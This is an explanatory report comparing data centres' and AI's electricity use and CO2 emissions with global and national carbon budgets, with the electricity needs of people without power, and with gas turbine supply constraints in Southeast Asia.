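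The IEA's lower figures are more consistent with what companies report. Google's location-based average was 345 g per kWh in 2024, and Microsoft's worldwide average was about 325 g in the year to June 2025. But both projections depend on demand. If AI-focused data centres outgrow the IEA's forecast, as the pace of chip sales suggests, emissions could reach 399 million tonnes in 2030 even at today's carbon intensity. That would require about 1,100 TWh of electricity, 16% more than the IEA expects.

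## How large are AI's emissions against carbon budgets?

If data centres' emissions grow as the IEA projects, they will total about 2.65 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2026 to 2035. That is 1.8% of what the world can still emit with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, and 0.25% of the equivalent for 2°C. AI would probably account for a little under half of these emissions.

### Why warming has a budget

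Natural processes remove CO2 from the air slowly, so warming depends mainly on the total amount people have ever emitted. The central estimate is that warming from CO2 roughly stops when net emissions reach zero. Warming rises nearly linearly with total emissions, by a central estimate of about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, so 2.65 billion tonnes would warm the world by about 0.001°C.

The budget for 1.5°C follows from the same relationship:

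1.5°C − 1.24°C − 0.10°C = 0.16°C

0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 = about 360 billion tonnes

360 − 220 = about 140 billion tonnes

Human activity had warmed the world by an average of 1.24°C in 2016–2025. The 0.10°C allows for pollutants other than CO2, including sulphur pollution, which cools the planet but will cool it less as countries clean it up. The 360 billion tonnes count from the middle of that decade, and people had emitted nearly all of the 220 billion by the end of 2025.

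Without intermediate rounding, this method gives 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, the figure in Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026). The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* gives 150 billion tonnes, based on the Global Carbon Budget 2026, an annual count by more than 90 research institutions. The difference of 20 billion tonnes is more than seven times what data centres would emit over the decade.

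The Global Carbon Project forecasts that the world will emit a record 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, with 38.2 billion from fossil fuels and cement and 5.1 billion from deforestation and other land use. At that rate, a carbon budget of 150 billion tonnes would last about three and a half years.

The estimates behind Climate Change Tracker also cover higher limits and better odds. All are in billions of tonnes from the start of 2026.

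| Warming limit | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 130 | 80 | 30 |
| 1.7°C | 500 | 390 | 300 |
| 2°C | 1,050 | 860 | 690 |

The Global Carbon Project's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) gave very similar budgets for a 50% chance of limiting warming to each level: 525 billion tonnes for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. These would last about 12 and 25 years at current emissions, according to CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency.

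The percentages cover only uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to CO2. Each budget could also be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants. That 200 billion tonnes is more than the remaining budget for 1.5°C.

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming. In the most ambitious path it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, according to the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). This would require removing CO2 from the air. Removal projects other than forest planting took out about 2 million tonnes worldwide in 2025 (based on figures in Friedlingstein, 2026), which is as much as data centres emit in about four days.

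### Adding up ten years of emissions

Data centres emitted about 175 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, or 0.4% of global CO2 emissions. If they emit 180 million tonnes in 2026 and that amount rises evenly to the 350 million that the IEA projects for 2035, their emissions will average 265 million tonnes a year and total 2.65 billion tonnes over the ten years.

| Case | Emissions in 2035, million tonnes | Total 2026–2035, billion tonnes | Share of 1.5°C budget | Share of 1.7°C budget | Share of 2°C budget |
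|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part of the IEA's projection | 171 | 1.2 | 0.8% | 0.25% | 0.12% |
| IEA's projection for all data centres | 350 | 2.65 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Faster growth | 614 | 4.0 | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Extreme growth | 1,005 | 8.0 | 5.3% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The shares are calculated from carbon budgets of 150, 500 and 1,050 billion tonnes. The emissions the IEA projects would use 0.3% of the budget for a 67% chance of staying below 2°C.

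The AI row assumes that AI-focused sites' share of data-centre emissions equals their share of data-centre electricity. That share rises from 32% in 2025 to 49% in 2030 in the IEA's projections, and is held at 49% after that. In the faster case, data centres use 1,700 TWh in 2035, as in the IEA's Lift-Off scenario, and carbon intensity stays at today's 361 g per kWh. In the extreme case, which is a stress test, AI reaches RAND's upper bound of 327 GW by 2030, data centres' emissions then level off, and their electricity gets no cleaner.

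The percentages for 1.5°C are easy to misread because they compare ten years of data-centre emissions with a budget that the whole world would use up in about three and a half years at the 2026 rate. Ten years of global emissions at that rate would total 433 billion tonnes, or 289% of the budget, and data centres would account for about 0.6% of that total. In the three and a half years before the budget ran out, data centres would use about 0.5% of it. The 2°C comparison doesn't have this problem, since that budget would last well beyond 2035.

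### Giving data centres a budget of their own

Fan and colleagues instead reserved 1% of the global carbon budget for data centres. This share was 4–5 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 11.5–13.5 billion for 2°C, depending on the probability of staying within each limit. They compared it with the industry's emissions from 2020 to 2050.

In the middle scenario, even with the lowest level of demand, data centres exceeded the 1.5°C allowance by about 3.4 billion tonnes, though they stayed within the 2°C allowance. With central demand, the average carbon intensity of their electricity would have to fall to 70–100 g per kWh from 2030 to meet the 1.5°C allowance, or to about 300 g for 2°C. Supplying all the electricity from solar or wind was enough to meet the 1.5°C allowance, but supplying half was not.

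One of the paper's assumptions makes AI's emissions look smaller against the carbon budget, and another makes them look larger. Fan and colleagues describe the 1% share as deliberately stringent, but it comes from an estimate that also includes data networks, and it is more than twice data centres' present share of global CO2. They also assume that carbon intensity falls only from 380 g per kWh in 2020 to 338 g in 2050, whereas the IEA's projections for data centres imply about 292 g by 2035.

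The paper's budgets also start in 2020, and the world has emitted about 250 billion tonnes since then. One per cent of today's 1.5°C budget is 1.5 billion tonnes, which data centres would use up during 2032 on the IEA's path. One per cent of today's 2°C budget is 10.5 billion tonnes, which they would use up in the late 2050s if their emissions stayed at 350 million tonnes a year after 2035.

### Four ways to divide the budget among countries

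The physics determines only the global total. Dividing it is a question of fairness, and the common rules give very different answers.

The simplest rule, often called grandfathering, gives each country its current share of emissions. Few philosophers defend this as fair, but it resembles what governments do when they promise percentage cuts from a base year, as rich countries did in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. It gives countries with many power stations and factories time to replace them, but critics can object that it rewards countries for having polluted more. The allowance for data centres in Fan and colleagues' study follows similar reasoning, in that the industry's fast growth does not entitle it to a bigger share.

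Dividing a carbon budget equally per person treats the atmosphere as common property. The Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued for this approach in 1991, as the philosopher Peter Singer did later, and Indian governments have often appealed to it. Critics object that people's needs differ, for example between cold and warm countries, and that dividing the remaining budget equally ignores who used up the rest.

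Before the Kyoto conference, Brazil proposed basing rich countries' targets on historical responsibility, measured by how much warming each had caused. The United States has emitted more fossil CO2 since 1850 than any other country, and China overtook the European Union for second place in 2026, according to Friedlingstein. More than half of all fossil emissions have come since 1990, after scientists had warned governments, which weakens the common objection that early emitters didn't know about the harm.

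Under the last rule, those most able to pay contribute the most. The 1992 UN climate convention refers to countries' "respective capabilities", and the research groups EcoEquity and the Stockholm Environment Institute turned this idea into a formula that combines past emissions with income above a basic level. A rich country with a clean grid could still owe a great deal under this rule, because it can pay for emissions cuts elsewhere.

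An equal share of 150 billion tonnes among 8.3 billion people is about 18 tonnes each. The table compares the first two rules using this figure and CSIRO's figures for each country's share of fossil emissions.

| | Budget by current emissions, billion tonnes | Budget by equal shares, billion tonnes | How long the equal share would last at current emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.5 | 6 | 1.2 years |
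| China | 48 | 25 | 2 years |
| European Union | 9 | 8 | 3.5 years |
| India | 12 | 26 | 9 years |

Data centres' share of the US carbon budget also depends on the rule used to divide the global budget among countries. US data centres used about 184 TWh in 2024, and the IEA expects their annual use to rise by 240 TWh by 2030. If use grows by the same amount each year and the grid's average carbon intensity stays at 373 g per kWh, they will emit about 0.64 billion tonnes from 2026 to 2030. That is 3% of the US budget if the global budget is divided by countries' current shares of emissions, but more than 10% if it is divided equally per person. Under a strict version of historical responsibility, the United States would have no budget left.

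### 147 million people's shares

Data centres would emit 2.65 billion tonnes by 2035. If the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C were divided equally, each person's share would be 18 tonnes, so data centres would use the entire shares of 147 million people, more than the population of Ethiopia. For 2°C, an equal share is about 127 tonnes, and data centres would use the shares of 21 million people.

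Spread over everyone on Earth, 2.65 billion tonnes sounds much less alarming, at about 320 kg each out of 18 tonnes. That would be a fair description if people everywhere benefited equally from data centres, but most of the computing, and probably most of the use relative to population, is in richer countries.

AI's electricity use probably caused 29–56 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2025. Ethiopia emits roughly 20 million tonnes a year from fossil fuels, and Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo emit well under 10 million each. All data centres together caused nearly nine times as much as Ethiopia. The average Ethiopian emits about 0.15 tonnes of fossil CO2 a year and, at that rate, would take 120 years to use up an 18-tonne share of the carbon budget.

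These comparisons reflect how little energy people in those countries use more than how much AI emits. They also depend on leaving out deforestation. According to CSIRO, Congo, Brazil and Indonesia together cause 57% of the world's net emissions from land-use change, so Congo's total is far above its fossil emissions.

### Budgets in law

None of these rules for sharing the global carbon budget is binding on governments. A few countries have set their own carbon budgets in law, and data centres take up a substantial part of Ireland's.

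Ireland's climate law of 2021 sets a limit on greenhouse gases for each five-year period. The limit was 295 million tonnes for 2021–2025 and is 200 million for 2026–2030. The government divided each limit among sectors, giving electricity 40 million tonnes in the first period and 20 million in the second. Data centres have no limit of their own, so emissions from their grid power count towards the electricity sector's limit.

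Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, or about 7 TWh, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. A proportional share of the 20-million-tonne electricity ceiling would be 4.4 million tonnes. Even if data centres used no more electricity than in 2024, their emissions would have to average about 126 g per kWh over the five years to stay within that share. At 200 g per kWh, they would emit 7 million tonnes, which is 35% of the electricity ceiling and 3.5% of the national budget. Other users of electricity would then have to emit less, or the electricity sector would exceed its ceiling.

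The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 works in a similar way but sets no binding limits for individual sectors. The national budget is 1,725 million tonnes for 2028–2032 and 965 million for 2033–2037. The table shows how much of each budget an illustrative 20 TWh a year of extra data-centre demand would use.

| Power supply | Emissions over five years | Share of 2028–2032 budget | Share of 2033–2037 budget |
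|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power at 125 g per kWh, about the British average in 2024 | 12.5 million tonnes | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| On-site gas at 490 g per kWh | 49 million tonnes | 2.8% | 5.1% |

The same demand takes up almost twice as large a share of the later period's budget, which is smaller. The grid should be cleaner by then, which would lower the figures in the grid row but not those in the gas row.

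National carbon budgets measure the effect of data centres imperfectly. They cover only emissions within a country's borders, so Ireland's budget includes emissions from powering services used across Europe, while a British company that rents computers in Texas adds nothing to the UK's total. Large power stations in Ireland and the UK also need permits for their emissions under trading schemes that cap the total. If governments keep to the caps, extra demand from data centres mainly raises the price of permits and forces cuts elsewhere.

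### Pledges by the United States, China and India

The climate pledges of the three largest national emitters set no separate limit for data centres. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects that US emissions will still fall by 1.3% this year. That is roughly 65 million tonnes. The IEA's projection for US data centres implies about 40 TWh of extra demand a year, which adds 15 million tonnes at the grid's average carbon intensity. Without that extra demand, the fall would be almost a quarter larger.

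China has promised to cut its greenhouse gases by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. For fossil CO2 alone, that would be about 0.9–1.2 billion tonnes a year. The IEA expects China's data centres to use 175 TWh more electricity a year by 2030. Generating it would emit around 95 million tonnes of CO2 a year at 550 g per kWh, roughly the current Chinese average. Other sectors would have to make cuts about a tenth larger to compensate, or less if the grid gets cleaner.

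India's pledge for 2030 limits emissions per unit of economic output, so its total emissions can keep rising as the economy grows. A data centre that earns a lot for the power it uses could help India meet the target while adding to the country's total emissions. Carbon Brief reports that India's emissions are set to rise by 4.4% in 2026. That increase is roughly 130 million tonnes, about three-quarters of the annual emissions of all the world's data centres.

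### "Under 1%, so negligible"

Data centres cause less than 1% of the world's emissions, and fossil fuel extraction is a far bigger threat to the carbon budget. Existing oil, gas and coal projects alone would cause almost seven times the pollution that the 1.5°C budget allows, according to *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026), a briefing from Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels.

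Data centres' small share of global emissions could grow if other emissions fall. UNEP's path requires greenhouse gas emissions to fall 45%, from 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025 to about 32 billion in 2035. If the rest of the world made the same cut while data centres doubled their emissions to 350 million tonnes, data centres' share would rise from 0.3% to 1.1%.

Growth in data centre emissions also matters more when global emissions are almost flat. Total CO2 emissions grew by an average of 0.3% a year in 2016–2025, according to Carbon Brief, or about 130 million tonnes. The IEA projects that data centre emissions will rise by 17–18 million tonnes a year, about a seventh of that. A few industries whose emissions rise by this much could keep global emissions from peaking.

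A yearly percentage also leaves out the emissions that new equipment will produce in later years. The on-site gas plants that the IEA expects data centres to have by 2030 would emit about 23–71 million tonnes a year, or 0.7–2.1 billion tonnes over 30 years. The upper total is not far below what all data centres would emit in the next ten years. The total could be much smaller if developers use the plants only until they get a grid connection.

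### "Growing while everything must shrink, so serious"

This argument is right about the direction. If data centres had to cut their emissions by the same 45% as everyone else, they would emit 96 million tonnes in 2035, about 254 million tonnes less than the IEA projects.

Making up for the difference would raise the emissions cut required of the rest of the world only slightly, from 45% to 45.4%. National pledges would reduce global emissions by only 11–15% by 2035 even if countries carried them out in full, according to UNEP. Almost all of the gap between those pledges and the required cut would remain even if data centres stopped growing.

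The argument also depends on the assumption that growth in electricity use means growth in emissions, which need not be true. Under a climate plan, some uses of electricity, such as electric cars and heat pumps, need to grow quickly because they replace fuel. Data centres don't automatically replace anything, and whether AI prevents emissions elsewhere is a separate question. But engineers already know how to generate electricity with little CO2, which is less true of making cement or flying long distances. On Fan and colleagues' figures, data centres powered entirely by solar or wind could keep growing and still stay within their 1.5°C emissions allowance.

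That depends on the clean power being additional, because the world isn't yet building enough of it to cover growing demand. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. Any extra demand that clean power doesn't meet adds to the emissions that aren't offset.

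## How does AI's electricity compare with what people without power need?

AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025. That is nearly five times the electricity needed to give each of the 655 million people without power 50 kWh a year, but less than a quarter of the amount needed to give each of them 1,000 kWh. Energy researchers use both levels, so whether AI uses more electricity than these people need depends on which level is chosen.

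### Who has no electricity

In 2024, 655 million people had no electricity, 563 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Tracking SDG 7*, the annual report on the UN's energy goal by the IEA, IRENA, UNSD, World Bank and WHO. Nigeria (87 million), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (85 million) and Ethiopia (57 million) account for about a third of the global total. Access is lowest in South Sudan, at 5% of the population, followed by Chad at 13% and Malawi at 16%.

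About 89 million people gained access to electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million because populations grew, according to *Tracking SDG7* (2026) by the international organisation Sustainable Energy for All (SEforALL). Across Africa, the share of people with electricity rose from 45% in 2010 to 62% in 2024, but the number without it fell only from 591 million to 581 million. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, only a third of people have access, compared with 83% in towns and cities.

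Giving everyone electricity by 2030 would require connecting about 177 million people a year, twice as many as in 2024. The World Bank and the African Development Bank lead the largest current effort, Mission 300, which aims to connect 300 million Africans by 2030. It has connected more than 50 million people since July 2023.

### What counts as access

Official statistics record access as a yes or no for each household. They leave out businesses, schools and hospitals, as the IEA acknowledges in *Defining energy access* (2020). A village can therefore count as having full access while its clinic has no power for a vaccine refrigerator. The statistics also cover little about the quality of service, and the five agencies warn that many connected households have electricity that is poor, unreliable or unaffordable.

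The IEA's count for 2024 is higher, at 730 million people without access. Part of the difference probably comes from the minimum each institution sets for access. The World Bank counts a small solar kit with several lights as access, while the IEA requires enough electricity for a "basic bundle" of lighting, phone charging and a radio, or about 50–75 kWh per household a year. The IEA also defines an "essential" bundle of 500 kWh and an "extended" one of 1,250 kWh.

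These amounts are per household, though people often misread them as per person. In a household of five, the basic bundle comes to only 10–15 kWh per person. Sources differ even on the World Bank's minimum level of supply, Tier 1, which the IEA puts at 4.5 kWh per household and Our World in Data's *Definition* puts at 22 kWh per person.

### The case for 1,000 kWh

The Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank, argues that all these thresholds are too low. Its Modern Energy Minimum is 1,000 kWh per person a year, with 250 kWh used at home and 750 kWh in the wider economy, including factories, shops and farms. The original proposal, *The Modern Energy Minimum* (Moss, Bazilian and colleagues, 2020), treats 100 kWh per person as an extreme poverty line, not a development goal.

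Every high-income country uses more than 3,000 kWh of electricity per person a year, with a median of 6,720 kWh, according to Energy for Growth Hub (2021). Across countries, 1,000 kWh per person corresponds to an income of about $6.85 a day, one of the higher poverty lines that researchers use.

That correlation does not show that supplying 1,000 kWh would make a country richer, because people also buy more electricity as their incomes rise. The IEA cites evidence that new connections alone do not create businesses or raise incomes in the short to medium term. People also need schooling, health care and loans. Reaching the Modern Energy Minimum is still a reasonable sign that a country has escaped deep poverty.

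In a guidebook, the IEA accepted 1,000 kWh as a long-term target but objected that people getting their first connection will start much lower. Todd Moss, the proposal's lead author, agrees in *The soft bigotry of low expectations*. The Energy for Growth Hub wants agencies to track the higher level as well as basic access, as they track several levels of income.

Evidence from new customers supports the IEA's point. Newly connected households in sub-Saharan Africa often use less than 50 kWh per person a year, according to IEA data in Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected*. Global Energy Alliance's *Structuring for the last mile* (2026) reports that recently connected customers, who are usually poorer and harder to reach, use less electricity than earlier customers did, both at first and over time.

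People use little electricity partly because they can't afford more. When the price for poor, newly connected households in Rwanda fell from 12 to 6 cents per kWh, they used about 30% more. But an increase of that size would take someone from 50 kWh a year to only 65, so cheaper power alone would leave most new customers far below 1,000 kWh, at least until they could buy more appliances or find work in businesses that use electricity.

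### Need against use

The calculation multiplies 655 million people by an amount of electricity each:

655 million × 50 kWh = 33 TWh a year

655 million × 1,000 kWh = 655 TWh a year

The table compares these and other levels with the electricity used in 2025 by AI-focused data centres (155 TWh) and by all data centres (485 TWh). The calculations use an assumed household size of five people.

| Level of supply | kWh per person | Total, TWh | Share of AI-focused data centres' use | Share of all data centres' use |
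|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Tier 1 (IEA's figure) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| IEA basic bundle | 10–15 | 7–10 | 4–6% | 1–2% |
| 50 kWh per person | 50 | 33 | 21% | 7% |
| IEA essential bundle | 100 | 66 | 42% | 14% |
| IEA extended bundle | 250 | 164 | 106% | 34% |
| Modern Energy Minimum | 1,000 | 655 | 423% | 135% |

AI-focused data centres used enough electricity to give each of the 655 million people without power 237 kWh. All data centres together used enough for 740 kWh each. If the IEA's projections for 2030 are right and the same number of people still lack power, those figures will rise to about 710 and 1,450 kWh. All data centres together would then use more than enough electricity to bring everyone without power up to the Modern Energy Minimum.

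At some levels, the efficiency of household appliances matters as much as the threshold. The IEA calculates that four light bulbs, a refrigerator, a fan, a television and a phone charger use 1,250 kWh a year if they are standard models and 420 kWh if they are efficient ones. For 655 million people in households of five, the standard models would use 164 TWh a year, slightly more than AI-focused data centres use, and the efficient ones would use 55 TWh, about a third of what the data centres use.

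Counting only people with no electricity also leaves out billions who have some but not much. About 3.8 billion people each use less than 1,000 kWh a year, according to Energy for Growth Hub's *Estimating the Modern Energy Minimum Gap* (2025). Raising every country's average per person to that level would have taken another 1,228 TWh in 2022, about 2.5 times what all data centres used in 2025. Because the calculation uses national averages, it leaves out poor people in countries above the threshold.

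The average person in sub-Saharan Africa uses 180 kWh of electricity a year for all purposes. Data centres in the United States used three times as much per American in 2024.

### Data centres against Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria

The IEA projects that data centres could use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030. Aczel and colleagues at the UN University calculate that this is nearly three times as much as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria use together, based on national figures from Ember, an energy research group.

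The arithmetic is sound. They estimate that data centres used 448 TWh in 2025, which they put at 2.7 times Pakistan's electricity consumption, 4 times Bangladesh's and 12 times Nigeria's. Those ratios imply that the three countries use about 166, 112 and 37 TWh respectively, or 315 TWh in total, and 945 TWh is 3.0 times that total.

However, this sets data centres' future use against the countries' current use. It also covers all data centres, although the university's press release, reprinted in UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), attributes the whole amount to AI in its headline. Dividing different estimates by the same 315 TWh gives:

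| | 2025 | 2030, against the countries' current use |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, UN University | 1.4 times | 3.0 times |
| AI's part, UN University | 0.3 times | 1.2 times |
| AI-focused data centres, IEA | 0.5 times | 1.5 times |

The roughly 650 million people in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria are mostly not the same people as the 655 million who have no electricity. Nigeria has 87 million people without power, but most people in the three countries have at least some. According to the UN University's figures, average use is about 660 kWh per person in Pakistan and 650 kWh in Bangladesh, but only about 170 kWh in Nigeria.

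Nigeria's low consumption accounts for much of the contrast. If Nigerians used as much electricity per person as Pakistanis do, the three countries would use about 427 TWh, and the 2030 ratio would fall from 3.0 to 2.2 with no change in data centres' electricity use.

The comparison shows how unequal electricity use is, though the figures for 2025 would show this more fairly. It is not evidence that data centres are using electricity these countries would otherwise have, since the ratio would be the same if data centres had no effect on Nigeria.

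### Money for access and money for AI

The comparison is even more lopsided in money than in electricity. International lenders, donors and private investors committed less than $2.5 billion to new electricity connections in sub-Saharan Africa in 2023, according to the IEA's *Financing Electricity Access in Africa* (2025). Reaching universal access there by 2035 would take about $15 billion a year, according to the IEA's *Lack of capital presents a major impediment to universal electricity access*.

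| | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Commitments to electricity access in sub-Saharan Africa, 2023 | under 2.5 |
| African governments' budgets for access, 2025 | 1.9 |
| Investment needed for universal access in the region by 2035 | 15 |
| Extra cost of making that supply affordable | 2–10 |
| Capital spending by five large technology companies, 2025 | over 400 |
| The same companies' expected spending, 2026 | over 700 |

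The five companies spent about $15 billion every two weeks in 2025. That would pay for half a gigawatt of AI data centres at the typical construction cost given by Epoch AI.

These figures measure different things. The companies' total covers more than AI. The $2.5 billion is promised money that recipients may spend over several years, and it excludes African governments' own budgets. The IEA keeps those budgets separate partly because adding them could count some money twice.

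More importantly, technology companies invest to make a profit. If one cancelled a data centre, its shareholders would probably look for another profitable investment, and rural power lines in Chad would rarely be profitable. The IEA expects about 40% of the money for universal access, or $6.2 billion a year, to come as grants or finance on easier terms than the market offers. That is nearly six times the 2019–2023 average and about 1.5% of what the five companies spent in 2025.

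A government could tax data centres and spend the revenue on electricity access, or the companies could donate the money. The comparison shows that the companies could afford either. But the case for doing so depends on their ability to pay, so it applies equally to any other industry with as much money.

### Why power saved in Virginia does not reach Malawi

Microsoft's data centres at Boydton, Virginia, use 3.11 TWh of electricity a year. That would give each of the roughly 18 million Malawians without electricity about 170 kWh a year, more than three times what newly connected people in the region often use.

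Switching off the Boydton data centres would not supply electricity to people in Africa who lack it, because no power line connects Virginia to Africa. Grid operators have to match generation to demand from moment to moment, so if the data centres used less, American power stations would generate less or serve other American customers. AI could still affect Malawi by changing fuel prices, equipment prices or interest rates, since fuel, equipment and money move between countries.

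More generation would not be enough even within Africa, because many people can't afford to use the existing supply. In 2014, half of the Kenyan households without electricity lived within about 200 metres of a low-voltage line, according to the IEA. High connection fees often keep such households off the grid. World Bank (2026) also lists the cost of wiring a home and the monthly bill as barriers.

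Estimates of how many people can't afford electricity vary with the level of service. The five agencies find that only 22% of households without access worldwide earn enough to pay for basic service each month. The IEA considers electricity affordable if it costs less than 5% of household income. By that test, about 220 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, or 40% of those without access, could not afford the basic bundle, and 400 million could not afford the essential one.

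Power companies have little reason to connect households that use only the basic bundle, since each would pay just $6–9 a year at 12 cents per kWh. The IEA's plan for universal access would cost nearly $150 billion over ten years. Spread over the 600 million people in the region who now lack power, that is about $1,250 for a household of five. At that cost, the household's bills would take more than a century to cover the investment. The true average would be somewhat lower because the plan also has to serve a growing population, and a solar kit for one home can cost far less than a grid connection.

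Many utilities are too financially weak to absorb such losses. The IEA reports that they are among the most indebted state-owned companies in sub-Saharan Africa, and many charge low prices and fail to collect all their bills. Governments often have to rescue them with money that could otherwise pay for new connections.

Borrowing is also expensive. Investors in African access projects want returns up to four times as high as they accept on grid projects in rich countries, because the projects are small and the customers and countries are risky. Lowering the cost of capital to rich-country levels would cut project costs by up to a quarter and make the basic bundle affordable for 40 million more people, but about 180 million would still be unable to pay.

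The places with the greatest need often get the least money. About 60% of households without electricity are in fragile or conflict-prone states, while half the finance goes to Angola, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria, Senegal and South Africa. Of these six, only Nigeria is among the three countries with the most people lacking power. Investors also favour towns, although 80% of people without electricity live in the countryside.

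AI didn't create Africa's electricity shortage, since close to 600 million Africans already lacked electricity in 2010, long before the current boom in AI data centres. Since 2010, Central and Southern Asia's share of the world's people without electricity has fallen from 36% to 3%, which the five agencies attribute to rapid grid expansion, cross-border power markets and rising incomes.

### What follows for priorities

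A basic supply of 50 kWh a year for each of the 655 million people without electricity would take 33 TWh. That is about 0.1% of what the world generates, and less than half of the 70 TWh by which data centres increased their use in 2025 alone. Companies can evidently finance and build supply on this scale within a year or two when customers can pay for it, so a global shortage of generating capacity can't explain why these people have no electricity.

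Climate targets are also a poor reason to withhold a basic electricity supply. Even if gas generated all 33 TWh, at 490 g of CO2 equivalent per kWh, the emissions would be about 16 million tonnes a year, well below the low estimate for AI in 2025. Supplying the Modern Energy Minimum from gas would emit about 320 million tonnes a year, more than all data centres emit now. The choice of power source would then matter much more, although the total would still be under 1% of the world's CO2 emissions.

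AI and households can compete directly for electricity when both depend on the same grid or the same new power station. During the COP31 climate conference in Türkiye in November 2026, Bruce Douglas, head of the industry group Global Renewables Alliance, asked, "Should new green electrons be used for air-conditioning, electrification or data centres?" allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports his concern that data centres are outbidding other customers for quick access to power. A government has to answer his question when it decides who gets the output of a new solar farm. However, a user in Virginia who sends fewer prompts does not free up electricity for a household in Malawi.

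## Does AI's growth make electricity harder to get in poorer countries?

Companies that build data centres in rich countries buy equipment, fuel and finance in the same markets as poorer countries. The evidence of harm is strongest for gas turbines. AI has lengthened the wait for turbines, which is delaying power plants in Southeast Asia, although most of the demand comes from other buyers. AI may also be raising the price of transformers and gas, though this effect is probably smaller. There is little sign so far that it diverts money or clean power from poor countries.

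### The queue for gas turbines

In a gas power station, burning gas spins a turbine that drives a generator. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, have taken about 90% of orders for large turbines since 2015. Worldwide orders rose 70% in 2025 to about 130 GW, the most in 25 years, according to the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026). The leading makers can build only 50–60 GW a year.

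Each new gas turbine order lengthens the wait for later buyers. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Mitsubishi Power executive Javier Cavada said that waits had grown from two years just after the pandemic to five or more. His company is now signing contracts for delivery in 2031–34. Jaffe (2026) reports that GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract by mid-2026, almost six years of output at 20 GW a year. More than half of that was reservations, not yet firm orders, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026), so the queue could shrink if some customers drop out.

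Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* attributes the 70% rise to orders "to power data centres", but the figure covers all orders. Data centres account for a much smaller share in the breakdown in the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026).

| Turbine orders in 2025 | GW | Share of world orders |
|---|---|---|
| Directly for US data centres | about 5 | 4% |
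| Other orders in US states with large or fast-growing data-centre demand | 24 | 18% |
| Other US orders | about 25 | 19% |
| Rest of the world | about 76 | nearly 60% |

If data centres caused every order in the first two rows, they would account for about 23% of the total. That is an upper limit for the United States, since utilities in those states also need power for factories and homes. Without these orders, buyers would still have ordered about 100 GW, far more than the makers can build, so there would be a shortage without AI, but a milder one.

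Data centres account for a larger share of the increase in turbine orders than of total orders. Orders outside the United States rose by a third, so American buyers accounted for roughly two-thirds of the worldwide increase. This helps explain why the IEA calls US data-centre demand "a major factor" in the surge in one report and says in another that data centres were not the main driver worldwide. Cavada says Saudi Arabia ordered more turbines than any country except the United States, partly to replace oil-fired plants. Many companies are also ordering early because they fear a longer wait later.

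Prices have risen along with the waits. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a think tank that favours renewable energy, puts the capital cost at about $2,400 per kilowatt, up from $700–1,000 two years earlier (*Global gas turbine shortages add to LNG challenges in Vietnam and the Philippines*, 2025). One developer paid GE Vernova a $25 million fee to reserve a turbine for 2030.

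An increase of $1,400–1,700 per kilowatt would add about 3–4 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, assuming the plant runs at 60% of capacity for 25 years and investors want a 10% return. That is a heavy burden in countries where households struggle to pay 12 cents. But the $2,400 figure comes from the head of an American power company, so costs elsewhere may be lower, and AI caused only part of the rise.

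### Delayed gas plants in Southeast Asia

Governments in six Southeast Asian countries want about 53 GW of new gas power by 2030. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects them to get 14.9 GW and finds that developers have secured turbines for only 11 GW (*Southeast Asia to deliver less than one-third of planned gas power capacity*).

| Country | Government target for 2030, GW | Expected, GW |
|---|---|---|
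| Vietnam | 29.4 | 3.7 |
| Malaysia (peninsula only) | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| Philippines | about 2 | 0.4 |
| Thailand | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Indonesia has secured turbines for 0.2 GW of the 8.4 GW it plans, the lowest share of the six countries. Singapore has secured them for all its major projects.

Turbine supply is only one of the obstacles. Two Vietnamese plants, O Mon IV and Hiep Phuoc, have probably secured their turbines, but IEEFA finds that they still lack contracts needed to complete their financing. Vietnam's Long Son plant was due to open in 2025 and is now planned for 2031–35. Its developers had signed only a preliminary turbine deal, in 2020. Disputes over fuel prices and who bears the costs have delayed other Vietnamese projects. A shorter turbine queue would therefore recover only some of the missing 38 GW, and AI accounts for only part of the queue.

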